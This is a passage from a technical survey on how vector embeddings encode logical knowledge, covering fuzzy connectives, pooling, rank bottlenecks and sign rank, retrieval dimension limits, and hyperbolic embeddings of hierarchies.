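On QUEST, a test with 1,727 queries over 325,000 Wikipedia documents, the method raised the mean average precision (a ranking score between 0 and 1) of the text encoder BGE-Large from 0.065 to 0.079. On NevIR, a test of negation, it raised the share of document pairs that the same encoder ranked correctly in both directions from 0.256 to 0.508. Plain fuzzy connectives, applied to BGE-Large's similarities on QUEST, did worse than an ordinary search with the whole query: the minimum scored 0.056, the product 0.054 and Łukasiewicz 0.063. These connectives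 are meant to combine degrees of truth, which similarities are not. The Łukasiewicz "and" also gave 22 to 41% of candidates a score of zero, depending on the encoder.

As logic, though, the new operators are weaker than the fuzzy ones. If $S_{AB}$ is 0.1 and $S_A$ is 0.5, "A and B" can get a score of −0.3, which is outside the 0 to 1 range for similarities. "A and B and C" needs its own formula, because applying the two-part formula twice gives worse results. Vexler and colleagues state these limits and present the operators as engineering rather than a closed algebra.

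### Unknown is different from false

If a knowledge base doesn't settle whether Ben is a nurse, an encoding that treats "Ben is a nurse" as false adds a claim to it. Guha (2017), in *Partial Knowledge in Embeddings*, argues that ordinary embeddings always add claims in this way. In TransE, the difference between two people's vectors either matches the vector for "friend" or doesn't, so the embedding describes a complete world in which every statement is true or false.

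That conclusion depends on reading "not asserted" as "false". A readout can avoid it by testing for truth and falsity separately, as BoxLitE does with its complement boxes. Luus, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Embeddings for Complex Query Answering*, give each coordinate a lower and an upper bound on its truth value. The interval $[1,1]$ means true, $[0,0]$ false and $[0,1]$ unknown. Negation turns $[l,u]$ into $[1-u,1-l]$, which leaves $[0,1]$ unchanged, as it should, because the negation of an unknown statement is also unknown.

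But intervals do not handle "or" correctly. Under the earlier rule, everyone on the staff works days or nights. Ana's shift is unknown, so "Ana works days" and "Ana works nights" both get $[0,1]$. All three versions of "or" in the table then give $[0,1]$ for "Ana works days or nights". The rule makes this statement certain, but one interval per atom cannot record a link between two atoms. All three versions also give $[0,1]$ for "Ana works days or doesn't work days", which is always true.

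Guha proposes using several embeddings, each of which fits all the given facts. A statement counts as true if it holds in all of them, false if it holds in none, and unknown otherwise. If some embeddings put Ana on the day shift and the rest put her on the night shift, this method correctly treats "Ana works days or nights" as true and each shift alone as unknown. This is the ordinary definition of entailment, with embeddings as the models.

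The drawback of a collection is the number of embeddings it can require. If nothing is known about $n$ atoms, an exact collection must cover all $2^n$ situations, since leaving one out amounts to asserting that it doesn't occur. Guha acknowledges that a collection also makes learning much more complicated, and suggests representing each entity by a cloud of points as a more compact alternative.

### Counting the theories

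No choice of geometry can avoid this cost for arbitrary theories. Two theories are equivalent if they have the same models, and every set of the $2^n$ situations is the set of models of some theory. There are therefore

$$2^{2^n}$$

inequivalent theories. Two atoms already give 4 situations and 16 theories. To tell all the theories apart, a vector needs at least $2^n$ bits, however complicated the readout.

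A vector with 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, which is $2^{16}$. If every bit pattern is usable, it can distinguish all theories about 16 atoms, but not all theories about 17. Doing the same for the hospital's 63 atoms would take $2^{63}$ bits, or about 141 trillion such vectors.

Restricted theories can need far fewer bits. If a theory only marks each atom as true, false or unknown, there are $3^{63}$ possibilities for the hospital, and 100 bits are enough. Horn rules with at most three conditions can express the hospital's facts and every instance of its rules. There are 41,728 ways to choose up to three of the 63 atoms as conditions, and each choice has 64 possible conclusions (an atom or a contradiction), so one bit per possible rule comes to about 2.7 million bits, which fit in 41 vectors.

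Fewer bits are needed because the rules are short. Horn theories with rules of any length still need many bits, as an example with 16 atoms shows. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight of the atoms, and for each choice a theory can include or omit a rule that forbids all eight from being true together. The situation in which exactly those eight are true breaks that rule and none of the others, so every selection of rules gives a different theory. Horn theories about 16 atoms therefore need at least 12,870 bits, compared with 65,536 for all theories.

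We can also have the readout apply the fixed rules and use the vector only for what varies. The rules permit 28 combinations of the hospital's six classes, so a vector with one bit for each combination can record anything we might know about one person's classes, including "or" statements.

### Pooling evidence from several sources

Networks often have to combine evidence from several vectors. An image model may average the vectors for different parts of a picture, and a graph neural network merges the vectors of neighbouring nodes. This step is called *pooling*. Schockaert (2022), in *Embeddings as Epistemic States*, asks when the pooled vector asserts what the combined evidence supports. Write $\Gamma(e)$ for the set of properties that the readout finds in a vector $e$, and $\diamond$ for the pooling operation. His *epistemic pooling principle* requires

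$$\Gamma(e\diamond f)=\Gamma(e)\cup\Gamma(f).$$

He also requires every set of properties to have some vector that encodes it.

To apply this to logic, let each property mean that the evidence rules out one particular situation. Suppose Ben reports that Ana works days or nights, and Dora reports that Ana doesn't work nights. The four coordinates stand for both shifts, days only, nights only and neither, in that order, and a 1 marks a situation that the report rules out. Ben's report is $(0,0,0,1)$ and Dora's is $(1,0,1,0)$. Taking the larger value in each coordinate gives $(1,0,1,1)$, which rules out everything except days only. The pooled vector therefore represents the fact that Ana works days, which neither report implies alone.

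Averaging cannot satisfy the principle if all vectors are allowed. Suppose $e$ has some property, and take any other vector $f$. Since $f$ is the average of $e$ and $2f-e$, it must also have the property, by the principle. So either every vector has the property or none does. Summation fails in the same way, because $f=e+(f-e)$.

Both operations work if no coordinate can be negative and a positive coordinate marks a property, because no negative value can then cancel a positive one. The maximum works without restrictions on the vectors. The componentwise product, which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, also works without restrictions if a zero marks the property, since zero times anything is zero.

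Schockaert proves that each of the four pooling operations needs at least one dimension per property, and so $2^n$ dimensions for arbitrary theories about $n$ atoms. This limit is tighter than the one from counting bits. With 4,096 coordinates, these operations can handle at most 12 atoms, and storing each number more precisely doesn't help. An unusual pooling operation could use a single coordinate by storing the marks as digits of one number and taking the maximum of each digit, but standard network layers don't operate on digits.

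### Checking a formula after pooling

A formula follows from the evidence if the evidence rules out every situation in which the formula is false. "Ana works days" is false in the last two of the four situations, so the readout must check that both of those coordinates are marked.

The final layer of a network usually computes a linear score, a weighted sum of the coordinates, and compares it with a threshold. If any positive number counts as a mark, this method cannot test whether two coordinates are both marked. Suppose the two coordinates are $(2,0)$ in one vector and $(0,2)$ in another, and the vectors agree everywhere else. Each vector lacks a mark, so both must fail the test. Their midpoint has $(1,1)$ and must pass. But the midpoint's score is the average of the two vectors' scores, so it cannot exceed the threshold if neither of them does.

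The maximum and the product avoid this if a score exactly at the threshold counts as a pass. For the maximum, all coordinates must be at or below 0 and the threshold is 0, so the sum of the relevant coordinates reaches the threshold only if each is 0. For the product, all coordinates must be at or above 0 and the score is minus the sum.

The same change doesn't make averaging work. If we repeatedly average a marked vector with the same unmarked one, every result must still be marked, but the results approach the unmarked vector. If the score is continuous and a score equal to the threshold passes, the unmarked vector would also pass.

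| Pooling | Coordinates for which the principle can hold | Linear check of any formula | Dimensions per property with $K$ levels of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | restricted, for example to non-negative numbers | no | at least $K$ |
| Sum | restricted, for example to non-negative numbers | no | at least $K$ |
| Maximum | any | yes, if coordinates have an upper limit | 1 |
| Componentwise product | any | yes, if coordinates are non-negative | at least $K$ |

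Averaging is too common to dismiss, and Schockaert looks for a weaker requirement that it could meet. Training tends to leave a gap between vectors that have a property and vectors that don't. We might therefore demand correct answers only for *clear-cut* vectors, in which each coordinate is either 0 or at least some margin $\Delta$. For these, the test

$$\Delta-\sum_i \max(0,\,\Delta-e_i)>0$$

succeeds exactly when all the relevant coordinates have a mark. This is the reply about code points again, with a little tolerance around each code.

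However, the average of two clear-cut vectors need not be clear-cut. With $\Delta=1$, averaging $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ gives $(0.5,0.5)$. The test then gives $1-0.5-0.5=0$ and fails, although the two sources together supply both marks. Marks of size $k\Delta$ would solve this for $k$ sources, but only if $k$ were known in advance. Schockaert leaves open whether gradient descent can learn to reason with such nearly binary vectors, and suggests that the difficulty helps explain why graph neural networks often do poorly on reasoning tasks they could solve in theory.

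### Rules between attributes

Many applications build an entity's vector from its known attributes and use that vector to predict other attributes, which doesn't require encoding arbitrary formulas. In *Modelling Monotonic and Non-Monotonic Attribute Dependencies with Embeddings*, Schockaert (2021) counts a rule as captured if the readout predicts the rule's conclusion from the vector of any entity whose attributes meet the rule's conditions. As with regions, the difficulty is capturing the intended rules without capturing others.

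Averaging with a linear readout fails on two Horn rules. Suppose nurses on night shifts get a bonus, and so do doctors on weekend shifts. Nothing gives a bonus to nurses on weekends or doctors on nights. But the attribute vectors satisfy

$$(\text{nurse}+\text{night})+(\text{doctor}+\text{weekend})=(\text{nurse}+\text{weekend})+(\text{doctor}+\text{night}).$$

In any number of dimensions, if both pairs on the left reach the bonus threshold, at least one pair on the right does too.

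A readout based on distance can separate the pairs that earn a bonus (nurse and night, doctor and weekend) from the pairs that don't (nurse and weekend, doctor and night). Suppose nurse is at $(-1,0)$, night at $(1,0)$, doctor at $(0,-1)$ and weekend at $(0,1)$. The average of each pair that earns a bonus is then at the origin, and the averages of the other two pairs are about 0.71 away from it. But if those other two pairs earn a day off instead, no placement captures all four rules without also capturing other rules.

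A simple non-linear step removes the limitation. Before computing a linear score, the readout applies ReLU to the average, which replaces negative coordinates with 0. Schockaert proves that this can capture exactly the rules that follow from any propositional knowledge base. His construction has one coordinate for each model of the knowledge base and one extra coordinate that is always 1. In each model's coordinate, an attribute gets 1 if it is true in that model and a large negative number if it is false.

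Take the single rule that every nurse is staff. Its models are "neither", "staff only" and "both", which gives the vectors

$$\text{nurse}=(-5,-5,1,1),\qquad \text{staff}=(-5,1,1,1).$$

For somebody known to be a nurse, ReLU leaves $(0,0,1,1)$. The dot product of this with the vector for staff is 2, so the readout predicts staff. For somebody known to be staff, ReLU leaves $(0,1,1,1)$, and the score for nurse is −3, so the readout predicts nothing new. A single model in which the attribute is false outweighs all those in which it is true, as entailment requires. The componentwise product can also capture any propositional knowledge base, even with a linear readout, if each attribute has one vector for building entities and another for prediction.

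Both methods can also handle rules with exceptions. Suppose nurses normally work on a ward, but we shouldn't assume this of a nurse who is also a manager. Such reasoning is *non-monotonic*, because a new fact can invalidate an earlier conclusion. Order embeddings pool an entity's attribute vectors by taking the maximum in each coordinate, and predict an attribute if its vector is nowhere larger than the entity's. They can capture any ordinary propositional knowledge base, but they cannot represent exceptions, because adding an attribute can never lower the entity's coordinates and so every earlier prediction survives. Methods that intersect regions have the same problem.

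The maximum can handle exceptions with a different readout. Let each coordinate record how strongly the evidence speaks against a situation, and let the readout assert whatever holds in the situations with the least evidence against them. With the situations in the order ward only, manager only, both, neither, let

$$\text{nurse}=(0,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5),\qquad \text{manager}=(1,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,1).$$

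For a nurse, "ward only" has the lowest value, so the readout predicts ward work. For a nurse who is also a manager, the maximum is $(1,0.5,0.5,1)$. "Manager only" and "both" are now tied, so the readout no longer predicts whether she works on a ward.

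## Working out how many dimensions are needed

Knowledge-graph programs, search engines and language models usually end with the same operation. The network turns a question into a query vector $h$, each candidate answer has a vector, and the candidate's score is the dot product of the two. For the question "Whose records may Ana read?", the candidates are the patients. The simplest readout includes a patient in the answer if the score is positive and leaves the patient out if it is negative.

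Suppose there are $m$ candidates and $d$ dimensions, and let the rows of the matrix $E$ be the candidates' vectors. The list of all $m$ scores is then

$$z = E\,h .$$

This is a weighted sum of the $d$ columns of $E$, with the coordinates of $h$ as weights, so every score list the network can produce lies in a subspace of at most $d$ dimensions of the $m$-dimensional space. The earlier layers only determine $h$, so making them larger doesn't enlarge the subspace. Researchers call this limit a *rank bottleneck*.

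With one dimension and three patients, the effect is easy to see. Put Carl at −2, Dora at −0.5 and Emil at 3. A positive $h$ asserts the fact for Emil alone, and a negative $h$ asserts it for Carl and Dora. No value of $h$ picks out Carl alone, or Dora and Emil together, so the readout can give only two of the eight patterns of plus and minus. Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction*, use a general limit on the number of patterns:

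$$2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{m-1}{i}.$$

For 1,000 candidates, 500 dimensions allow at most half of all patterns, and 400 dimensions allow fewer than one in a billion. But a hospital needs only one pattern for each question, and these patterns may fit into far fewer dimensions.

### Sign rank

Suppose three doctors each treat one patient. The matrix $S$ below has a row for each doctor and a column for each patient, with a plus where the readout should output "treats". Each entry of the matrix $M$ is a number with the same sign as the corresponding entry of $S$.

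$$S=\begin{pmatrix}+&-&-\\-&+&-\\-&-&+\end{pmatrix}\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&-1\\-1&2&-1\\-1&-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of its rows whose weighted sums give all the others. $M$ has rank 2, because its third row is minus the sum of the first two. The *sign rank* of $S$ is the smallest rank of any real matrix with the signs of $S$. It cannot be 1, because the rows of a rank-1 matrix are all multiples of a single row, so any two have either the same signs throughout or opposite signs throughout, which is not true of $S$. Since $M$ has the signs of $S$, the sign rank of $S$ is 2.

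Let $H$ be the matrix whose rows are the query vectors. The table of scores is then $HE^{\mathsf T}$, whose rank is at most $d$. If every score has the right sign, this table is one of the matrices covered by the definition of sign rank, so $d$ is at least the sign rank. Conversely, any matrix of rank $d$ can be factored into query vectors and candidate vectors with $d$ coordinates each. The sign rank is therefore exactly the number of dimensions required if we can choose all the vectors freely.

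The number of dimensions needed can stay small as the hospital grows. If a million patients are represented by different points on a circle in a plane, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. Adding a third coordinate, equal to 1 for every patient, allows each doctor's vector to represent such a line, with the sign of its dot product with a patient's vector showing which side the patient is on. Three dimensions are therefore enough for a million doctors with one patient each.

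Like full expressivity, sign rank concerns only facts and guarantees nothing about the hospital's rules.

### Ranking, signs and distributions

Badreddine and colleagues give lower bounds for three tasks. In the table, $S$ is the matrix of signs for a knowledge graph, with one row for each entity-relation pair. $Y$ is $S$ with each plus replaced by 1 and each minus by 0.

| Task | Requirement for each query | To handle every graph with $m$ entities | To handle one given graph |
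|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | right answers score above wrong ones | $m-1$ | sign rank of $S$, minus 1 |
| Signs | right answers score above 0, wrong ones below | $m$ | sign rank of $S$ |
| Distributions | right answers all get one score, wrong ones all get a lower one | $m-1$ | rank of $Y$, minus 1 |

Ranking can save a dimension because each query may have its own cut-off. Subtracting the cut-offs from the table of scores changes its rank by at most 1. (For distributions, $m-1$ becomes $m$ if the high and low scores must be the same for all queries.)

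The dimensions in the third column are impractical for large graphs. Industrial knowledge graphs have between a hundred thousand and a billion entities, while embeddings have between a hundred and ten thousand dimensions. But no one needs a model that could represent every possible graph, so the last column is more useful. It applies to bilinear models such as ComplEx and to any neural model that ends in a dot product, even one that uses a language model to compute $h$.

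Representing distributions can take many more dimensions than representing signs. For the million doctors with one patient each, $Y$ has a single 1 in every row and column, so its rank is a million and the distributions need at least 999,999 dimensions, compared with three for the signs. The difference matters for systems that combine the probabilities of several facts to answer a complex question, because these systems depend on the size of the scores as well as their order.

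### A polynomial for each query

Computing sign rank is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. But a construction that Noga Alon, Peter Frankl and Vojtěch Rödl published in 1985 gives an upper limit on sign rank. Badreddine and colleagues apply it to knowledge graphs. If no query has more than $c$ correct answers, $2c+1$ dimensions are enough to get every sign and ranking right.

Line the patients up at positions 1, 2, 3 and so on. If Ana may read two records, $c=2$ and the patient at position $t$ gets the five-dimensional vector $(1,t,t^2,t^3,t^4)$. Suppose the two records belong to the patients at positions 3 and 7. We need a polynomial that is positive there and negative at every other position, so we make it cross zero just before and just after each of them:

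$$p(t)=-(t-2.5)(t-3.5)(t-6.5)(t-7.5).$$

Multiplying this out gives

$$p(t)=-426.5625+415\,t-141.5\,t^2+20\,t^3-t^4 .$$

The five coefficients are the query vector, $(-426.5625,\;415,\;-141.5,\;20,\;-1)$. Its dot product with the vector of the patient at position $t$ is $p(t)$, which is about 3.9 at positions 3 and 7, −6.6 at positions 4 and 6, and −14.1 at position 5. With $c$ answers, the polynomial needs at most $2c$ crossings, so it needs at most $2c+1$ coefficients, however many patients there are.

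However, the scores differ greatly in size. At position 100, $p(t)$ is about −81 million, compared with 3.9 for a right answer. Storing the coefficient 20 as 19.9, an error of half a percent, lowers the score at position 7 by 34.3, and the readout then misses one of Ana's two patients.

Answers that are adjacent in the ordering share one pair of crossings, so a good ordering reduces the number of dimensions needed. In FB15k-237, a common test graph with 14,541 entities, a query has 3.8 right answers on average, but one query has 4,364. The basic construction therefore uses 8,729 dimensions. Badreddine and colleagues reordered the entities with a quick heuristic and reduced this to 1,185. For ogbl-biokg, a biomedical graph with 93,773 entities, reordering reduced the number from 58,657 to 6,051.

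These dimensions are sufficient, but smaller ones may be too, so a model with 1,000 dimensions is not necessarily too small for either graph. The construction also works only for models in which the query vector can be chosen freely. Bilinear models compute the query vector from the entity's own vector, and the smallest dimension known to be sufficient for them can be the sign rank multiplied by twice the number of relations.

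### Mixing several outputs

Another way to avoid the bottleneck is to replace the linear output layer. Models often turn scores into probabilities with *softmax*, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Badreddine and colleagues compute $K$ different query vectors $f_1(h),\dots,f_K(h)$ from the same $h$, apply softmax to the scores of each, and average the results:

$$P=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(h)\,\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(E\,f_k(h)\bigr).$$

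The weights $\pi_k$ add up to 1 and depend on the query. Averaging removes the bottleneck because the logarithm of an average of softmaxes is not linear in the query vectors, even apart from a constant shift, as the logarithm of a single softmax is. On FB15k-237, a mixture with $K=4$ and 200 dimensions produced a table of log-probabilities with rank 14,501, close to the number of entities. The mixture had only 10% more parameters than the original model, because all four query vectors use the same entity vectors.

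The table shows how much the mixture changed the mean reciprocal rank, averaged over five models at 200 dimensions and four at 1,000.

| Dataset | Entities | Change with 200 dimensions | Change with 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 14,541 | +0.006 | +0.002 |
| Hetionet | 45,158 | +0.022 | +0.035 |
| ogbl-biokg | 93,773 | 0.000 | +0.024 |
| openbiolink | 180,992 | +0.015 | +0.021 |

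The larger and denser graphs gained most, as the theory predicts. A mixture can also improve scores with far fewer added parameters than extra dimensions require. On openbiolink, DistMult with 200 dimensions scored 0.302 with 36.2 million parameters. Adding a mixture raised the score to 0.314 with 36.5 million parameters, while going to 1,000 dimensions without a mixture raised it to 0.316 with 181 million. However, each training step on openbiolink took 1.7 to 2.8 times as long with the mixture.

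Some of the improvement comes from the extra layers $f_k$ rather than from mixing. With 1,000 dimensions, DistMult scored 0.801 on ogbl-biokg and its four-part mixture scored 0.837. A version with the extra layers but only one softmax, which still has the bottleneck, scored 0.821, so the layers account for more than half of the gain on that graph.

### Retrieving every pair of documents

Search engines that compare a query vector with document vectors have the same bottleneck. Logical operators make it worse, because "and" and "or" can group documents that otherwise have little in common. One query in the QUEST dataset asks for "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels". *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) examines how many dimensions the vectors need if users may want any combination of documents.

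Their theorem applies to vectors of length 1. Suppose that for every set of $k$ out of $n$ documents, there is a query that scores each document in the set at least $2\gamma$ higher than every document outside it. Then

$$d\;\ge\;\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)} .$$

To prove this, take the query vectors for two different sets. Some document $i$ belongs only to the first set, and some document $j$ only to the second. The first query scores $i$ at least $2\gamma$ above $j$, and the second scores $j$ at least $2\gamma$ above $i$, so the query vectors must be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $1+\gamma$. The large ball has $(1+1/\gamma)^d$ times the volume of a small one, so there can be at most that many sets.

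Weller and colleagues regard a gap of 0.2 as roughly standard. With that gap, at least 17 dimensions are needed for all pairs from a billion documents, and at least 3,296 for all sets of a thousand from a million documents. The second figure is close to the 4,096 dimensions of the largest embeddings in research.

Weller and colleagues then tested how many dimensions are needed in practice. They dropped the language model and optimized the query and document vectors directly, using the right answers, until every query returned its own pair of documents. For each number of dimensions $d$, they added documents until the optimization failed. A cubic curve fitted the breaking points closely. Extrapolating the curve far beyond the tested sizes gives a limit of about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096.

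The paper also introduces a dataset called LIMIT. Its 50,000 short documents each describe what an invented person likes, and its 1,000 queries have the form "Who likes apples?" Each query has two right answers, drawn from a group of 46 documents. Those 46 documents form 1,035 possible pairs, and the queries cover nearly all of these pairs. The best embedding models of 2025 placed at most about 20% of the right answers among their top 100 results.

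In a smaller version with only the 46 relevant documents, the embedding model E5-Mistral, with 4,096 dimensions, placed 29.5% of the right answers in its top two. BM25, a classic keyword-matching method, reached 97.8%, but its score fell by 89% when Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items with synonyms. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every query correctly after reading all 46 documents and all the queries together.

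### Margins and precision

The first version of Weller and colleagues' paper based its theorem on sign rank, without requiring a gap. But by the polynomial construction, the sign rank for "every set of $k$ documents" is at most $2k+1$ regardless of the number of documents, so five dimensions are enough for all pairs, even from a billion documents. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) made this objection in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* and concluded that dimension alone cannot explain the failures on LIMIT. The 2026 version of Weller and colleagues' paper moves the sign-rank argument to an appendix and uses the theorem that requires a gap instead.

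A gap matters because real vectors contain errors. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the gap that the five-dimensional construction guarantees when all vectors have length 1. For pairs from 46 documents, the formula gives about 0.00000002. Numbers in a common 16-bit format are about 0.0005 apart just below 1, so rounding could easily reverse the order of two documents. With enough dimensions, the gap can be about 0.73.

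The gap has an upper limit, however many dimensions are used. Wang, Yin and colleagues, in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval*, derive a limit that approaches $1/\sqrt{k}$ when there are many more than $k$ documents. For sets of a thousand, this is about 0.03. The figure of 3,296 dimensions assumes a gap of 0.2, which no embedding can achieve for sets of that size, so the figure is a weak guide to how many dimensions a search engine needs. The figure for pairs doesn't have this problem.

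Bangachev and colleagues settle how many dimensions a gap near the ceiling requires. If users may want any $k$ documents, the answer is proportional to

$$k\,\log(n/k).$$

For pairs, going from a million documents to a billion increases the number of dimensions needed by only about half. The proof starts with vectors in a large space and projects the document vectors at random into a smaller one. It then shows that suitable query vectors must exist in the smaller space, without constructing them. A larger gap also helps with new queries. If every set of $k$ documents is retrievable with a gap of $2\gamma$ around a threshold of zero, so is every set of up to $k+2\gamma k$ documents.

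Most relations in a knowledge base don't contain every possible set of answers. Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta (2019), in *What relations are reliably embeddable in Euclidean space?*, studied which relations can be embedded with a margin between related and unrelated pairs. They give each entity two vectors, one for when it comes first in a pair and one for when it comes second. A pair is related if the dot product of the corresponding vectors reaches a threshold. An embedding is *$\delta$-robust* if no vector is longer than 1 and every unrelated pair scores at least $\delta$ below the threshold.

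Relations with few links per entity do well. If nobody in the hospital supervises more than nine people or has more than four supervisors, "supervises" has an embedding with

$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{9\cdot 4}}=\frac16 ,$$

however large the hospital is. Robust embeddings also need few dimensions, on the order of $\log n/\delta^2$ for $n$ entities, and each coordinate can then be a single bit.

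Dense relations without a pattern need many dimensions. Suppose a coin toss decides, for each pair among $n$ people, whether one may read the other's record. The required dimension is then almost certain to be at least on the order of $n/\log n$, and $\delta$ at most on the order of $\log n/\sqrt n$, because only a tiny fraction of the $2^{n^2}$ possible relations have a small sign rank. Density alone does not require many dimensions, since one dimension can represent "every member of staff may read every patient's record".

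Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta recommend designing embeddings for robustness. Finding the smallest possible dimension is NP-hard, but semidefinite programming, a standard optimization method, can find the largest possible $\delta$ efficiently. Minimizing the dimension can also be self-defeating, because for some undirected graphs it requires a number of bits per coordinate that grows exponentially with the number of entities.

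### Encodings that training doesn't find

Even when a good embedding exists, training may miss it. Weller and colleagues trained their free vectors with InfoNCE, a loss that falls as a query's right answers receive a larger share of the softmax total. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which treats each pairing of a query with a document as a separate yes-or-no decision. When the right answers were pairs of documents, they found working vectors in about five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. The cubic curve and its forecasts therefore reflect the training loss rather than a geometric limit. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that sigmoid losses need fewer dimensions, but point out that developers of text embeddings almost never use them because they perform worse on text.

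Evidence from LIMIT also suggests that training is the problem. Free vectors could handle its 46 relevant documents in 12 dimensions, even with InfoNCE, so E5-Mistral's 4,096 dimensions were more than enough.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) separated the two possible causes on 20 datasets. They kept the document vectors of two existing models fixed and used the right answers to search for the best vector for each query. These vectors retrieved over 95% of the right answers on nearly all the datasets. The models' own query vectors rarely retrieved more than 50%, even after further training on queries from the same dataset.

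On LIMIT, the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-4B learned its training queries perfectly but retrieved only 6.8% of the right answers for new queries, although it had seen all 46 relevant documents in training. Wikum and colleagues tried only one training setup, so another might raise that figure.

The 95% is less impressive than it looks, at least for LIMIT. Random document vectors in 768 dimensions would also pass this test, because the sum of two random vectors is much closer to both of them than to any of the other 49,998. It is much harder to compute a good query vector from the words of the query than to arrange the documents so that such a vector exists for every pair.

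Wikum and colleagues prove that this can be hard even for a simple task. In their task, each document has a code of zeros and ones, and each digit of the correct document's code depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords. Changing "waterproof insulated jacket" to "lightweight waterproof jacket" can therefore change the code completely. A small network with one hidden layer can compute the right query vector every time. But any learner that uses only averages over the training data, as gradient descent approximately does, needs exponentially many averages to do better than chance. An algorithm that uses individual examples can solve the same task quickly with linear algebra, so the difficulty comes from the learning method.

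*Multi-vector* models use a different scoring method that can help with both problems. They keep a separate vector for each word or word fragment, match each query vector with the most similar vector in the document, and add up these similarities. Taking the best match is not a linear operation, so the bottleneck doesn't apply. It also lets the model compare words directly. After training on LIMIT, a multi-vector model retrieved 99.8% of the right answers for new queries.

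For some tasks, the number of dimensions is the obstacle. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs patterns of relevance for which single vectors need exponential size to rank every right answer above every wrong one, while multi-vector embeddings need only polynomial size. These patterns must include queries with very many right answers, since the polynomial construction would otherwise give a small single-vector embedding. On the paper's benchmark, ANDOR, further training barely improved single-vector models but substantially improved multi-vector ones.

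## Encoding hierarchies in flat and hyperbolic space

Hierarchies are common enough to have their own line of research. In a hierarchy, the right answers for a class are all the classes above it. "Every charge nurse is a nurse" and "every nurse is staff" entail "every charge nurse is staff", so an exact encoding must capture the inclusions that follow from chains of any length.

Hierarchies also grow quickly. If every class has ten subclasses, there are a thousand classes three levels down and a million six levels down. In flat (Euclidean) space, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by only $2^d$ in $d$ dimensions. In *hyperbolic space*, which has constant negative curvature, the volume of a ball grows exponentially with its radius, much as the number of classes in a hierarchy grows with its depth. This similarity led researchers to try hyperbolic embeddings.

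### Distances in the Poincaré ball

The Poincaré ball represents all of hyperbolic space inside an ordinary ball of radius 1, with the distance

$$d(x,y)=\operatorname{arcosh}\left(1+\frac{2\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert x\rVert^2)(1-\lVert y\rVert^2)}\right).$$

Near the boundary the denominator is tiny, so distances become very large. Two points at Euclidean distance 0.99 from the centre, in perpendicular directions, are each at hyperbolic distance 5.29 from the centre and 9.89 from each other. That is 93% of the length of the route through the centre, and the percentage approaches 100% as the points move outwards. In flat space it is 71% at any scale. Distances in a tree behave similarly, since the only path between two siblings runs through their parent.

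Maximilian Nickel and Douwe Kiela used this space for their *Poincaré embeddings* in 2017. Training pulls the points for related concepts together and pushes unrelated ones apart. Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't be used alone to tell which of two concepts is more general. Nickel and Kiela use a score that also depends on how far each concept lies from the centre.

*Entailment cones*, which Octavian Ganea, Gary Bécigneul and Thomas Hofmann introduced in 2018, use geometry to encode the direction of the subclass relation. Each concept has a cone that opens outwards, and its subclasses must lie inside that cone. The cones narrow towards the boundary. With one choice of constants, the angle between axis and edge is 27° for a concept at distance 0.8 from the centre and 6° for one at 0.95.

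### Sarkar's construction and its price

Rik Sarkar showed in 2011 how to embed a tree without any training. De Sa, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings*, describe the procedure for two dimensions:

1. Put the root at the centre and space its children evenly on a circle of hyperbolic radius $\tau$.
2. For each child, apply a reflection that moves it to the centre and preserves all hyperbolic distances.
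3. Space that child's own children evenly on a circle of radius $\tau$, leaving one position for the parent, and reflect everything back.
4. Repeat until every node has a place.

Every edge now has length $\tau$, and dividing by $\tau$ recovers the distances in the tree approximately. The *worst-case distortion* is the largest factor by which the embedding stretches any distance, divided by the smallest, so a perfect embedding scores 1. If no node has more than $D$ neighbours, the distortion is at most $1+\varepsilon$ when

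$$\tau=\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\cdot 2\log\frac{2D}{\pi}.$$

Any tree can be embedded in two-dimensional hyperbolic space with as little distortion as one likes, but for some trees this is impossible in flat space, however many dimensions it has.

The cost is precision. De Sa and colleagues show that a hyperbolic distance of $d$ takes about $d$ bits to express, whereas a flat one takes about $\log d$. If the longest path in the tree has $\ell$ edges, the coordinates need on the order of

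$$\frac{\ell}{\varepsilon}\log D$$

bits, and for some trees no other construction does better. A bushy tree is cheap because $D$ appears inside a logarithm, but a long chain is expensive. Extra dimensions reduce the number of bits only until there are about $\log D$ of them.

On WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, the two-dimensional construction reached a mean average precision of 0.989, compared with 0.87 for Poincaré embeddings in 200 dimensions. But it needed almost 500 bits per number, whereas 32 bits were enough with ten dimensions.

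### Running out of digits

Ordinary hardware handles numbers of up to 64 bits. Mishne, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *The Numerical Stability of Hyperbolic Representation Learning*, calculate that 64-bit numbers can represent points in the Poincaré ball up to a distance of about 38 from the centre. Farther out, the norm rounds to 1, which places the point on the boundary, infinitely far from the centre. For a tree with up to ten neighbours per node and distances accurate to within 10%, Sarkar's formula gives $\tau\approx 41$, which puts even the root's children beyond the 64-bit limit.

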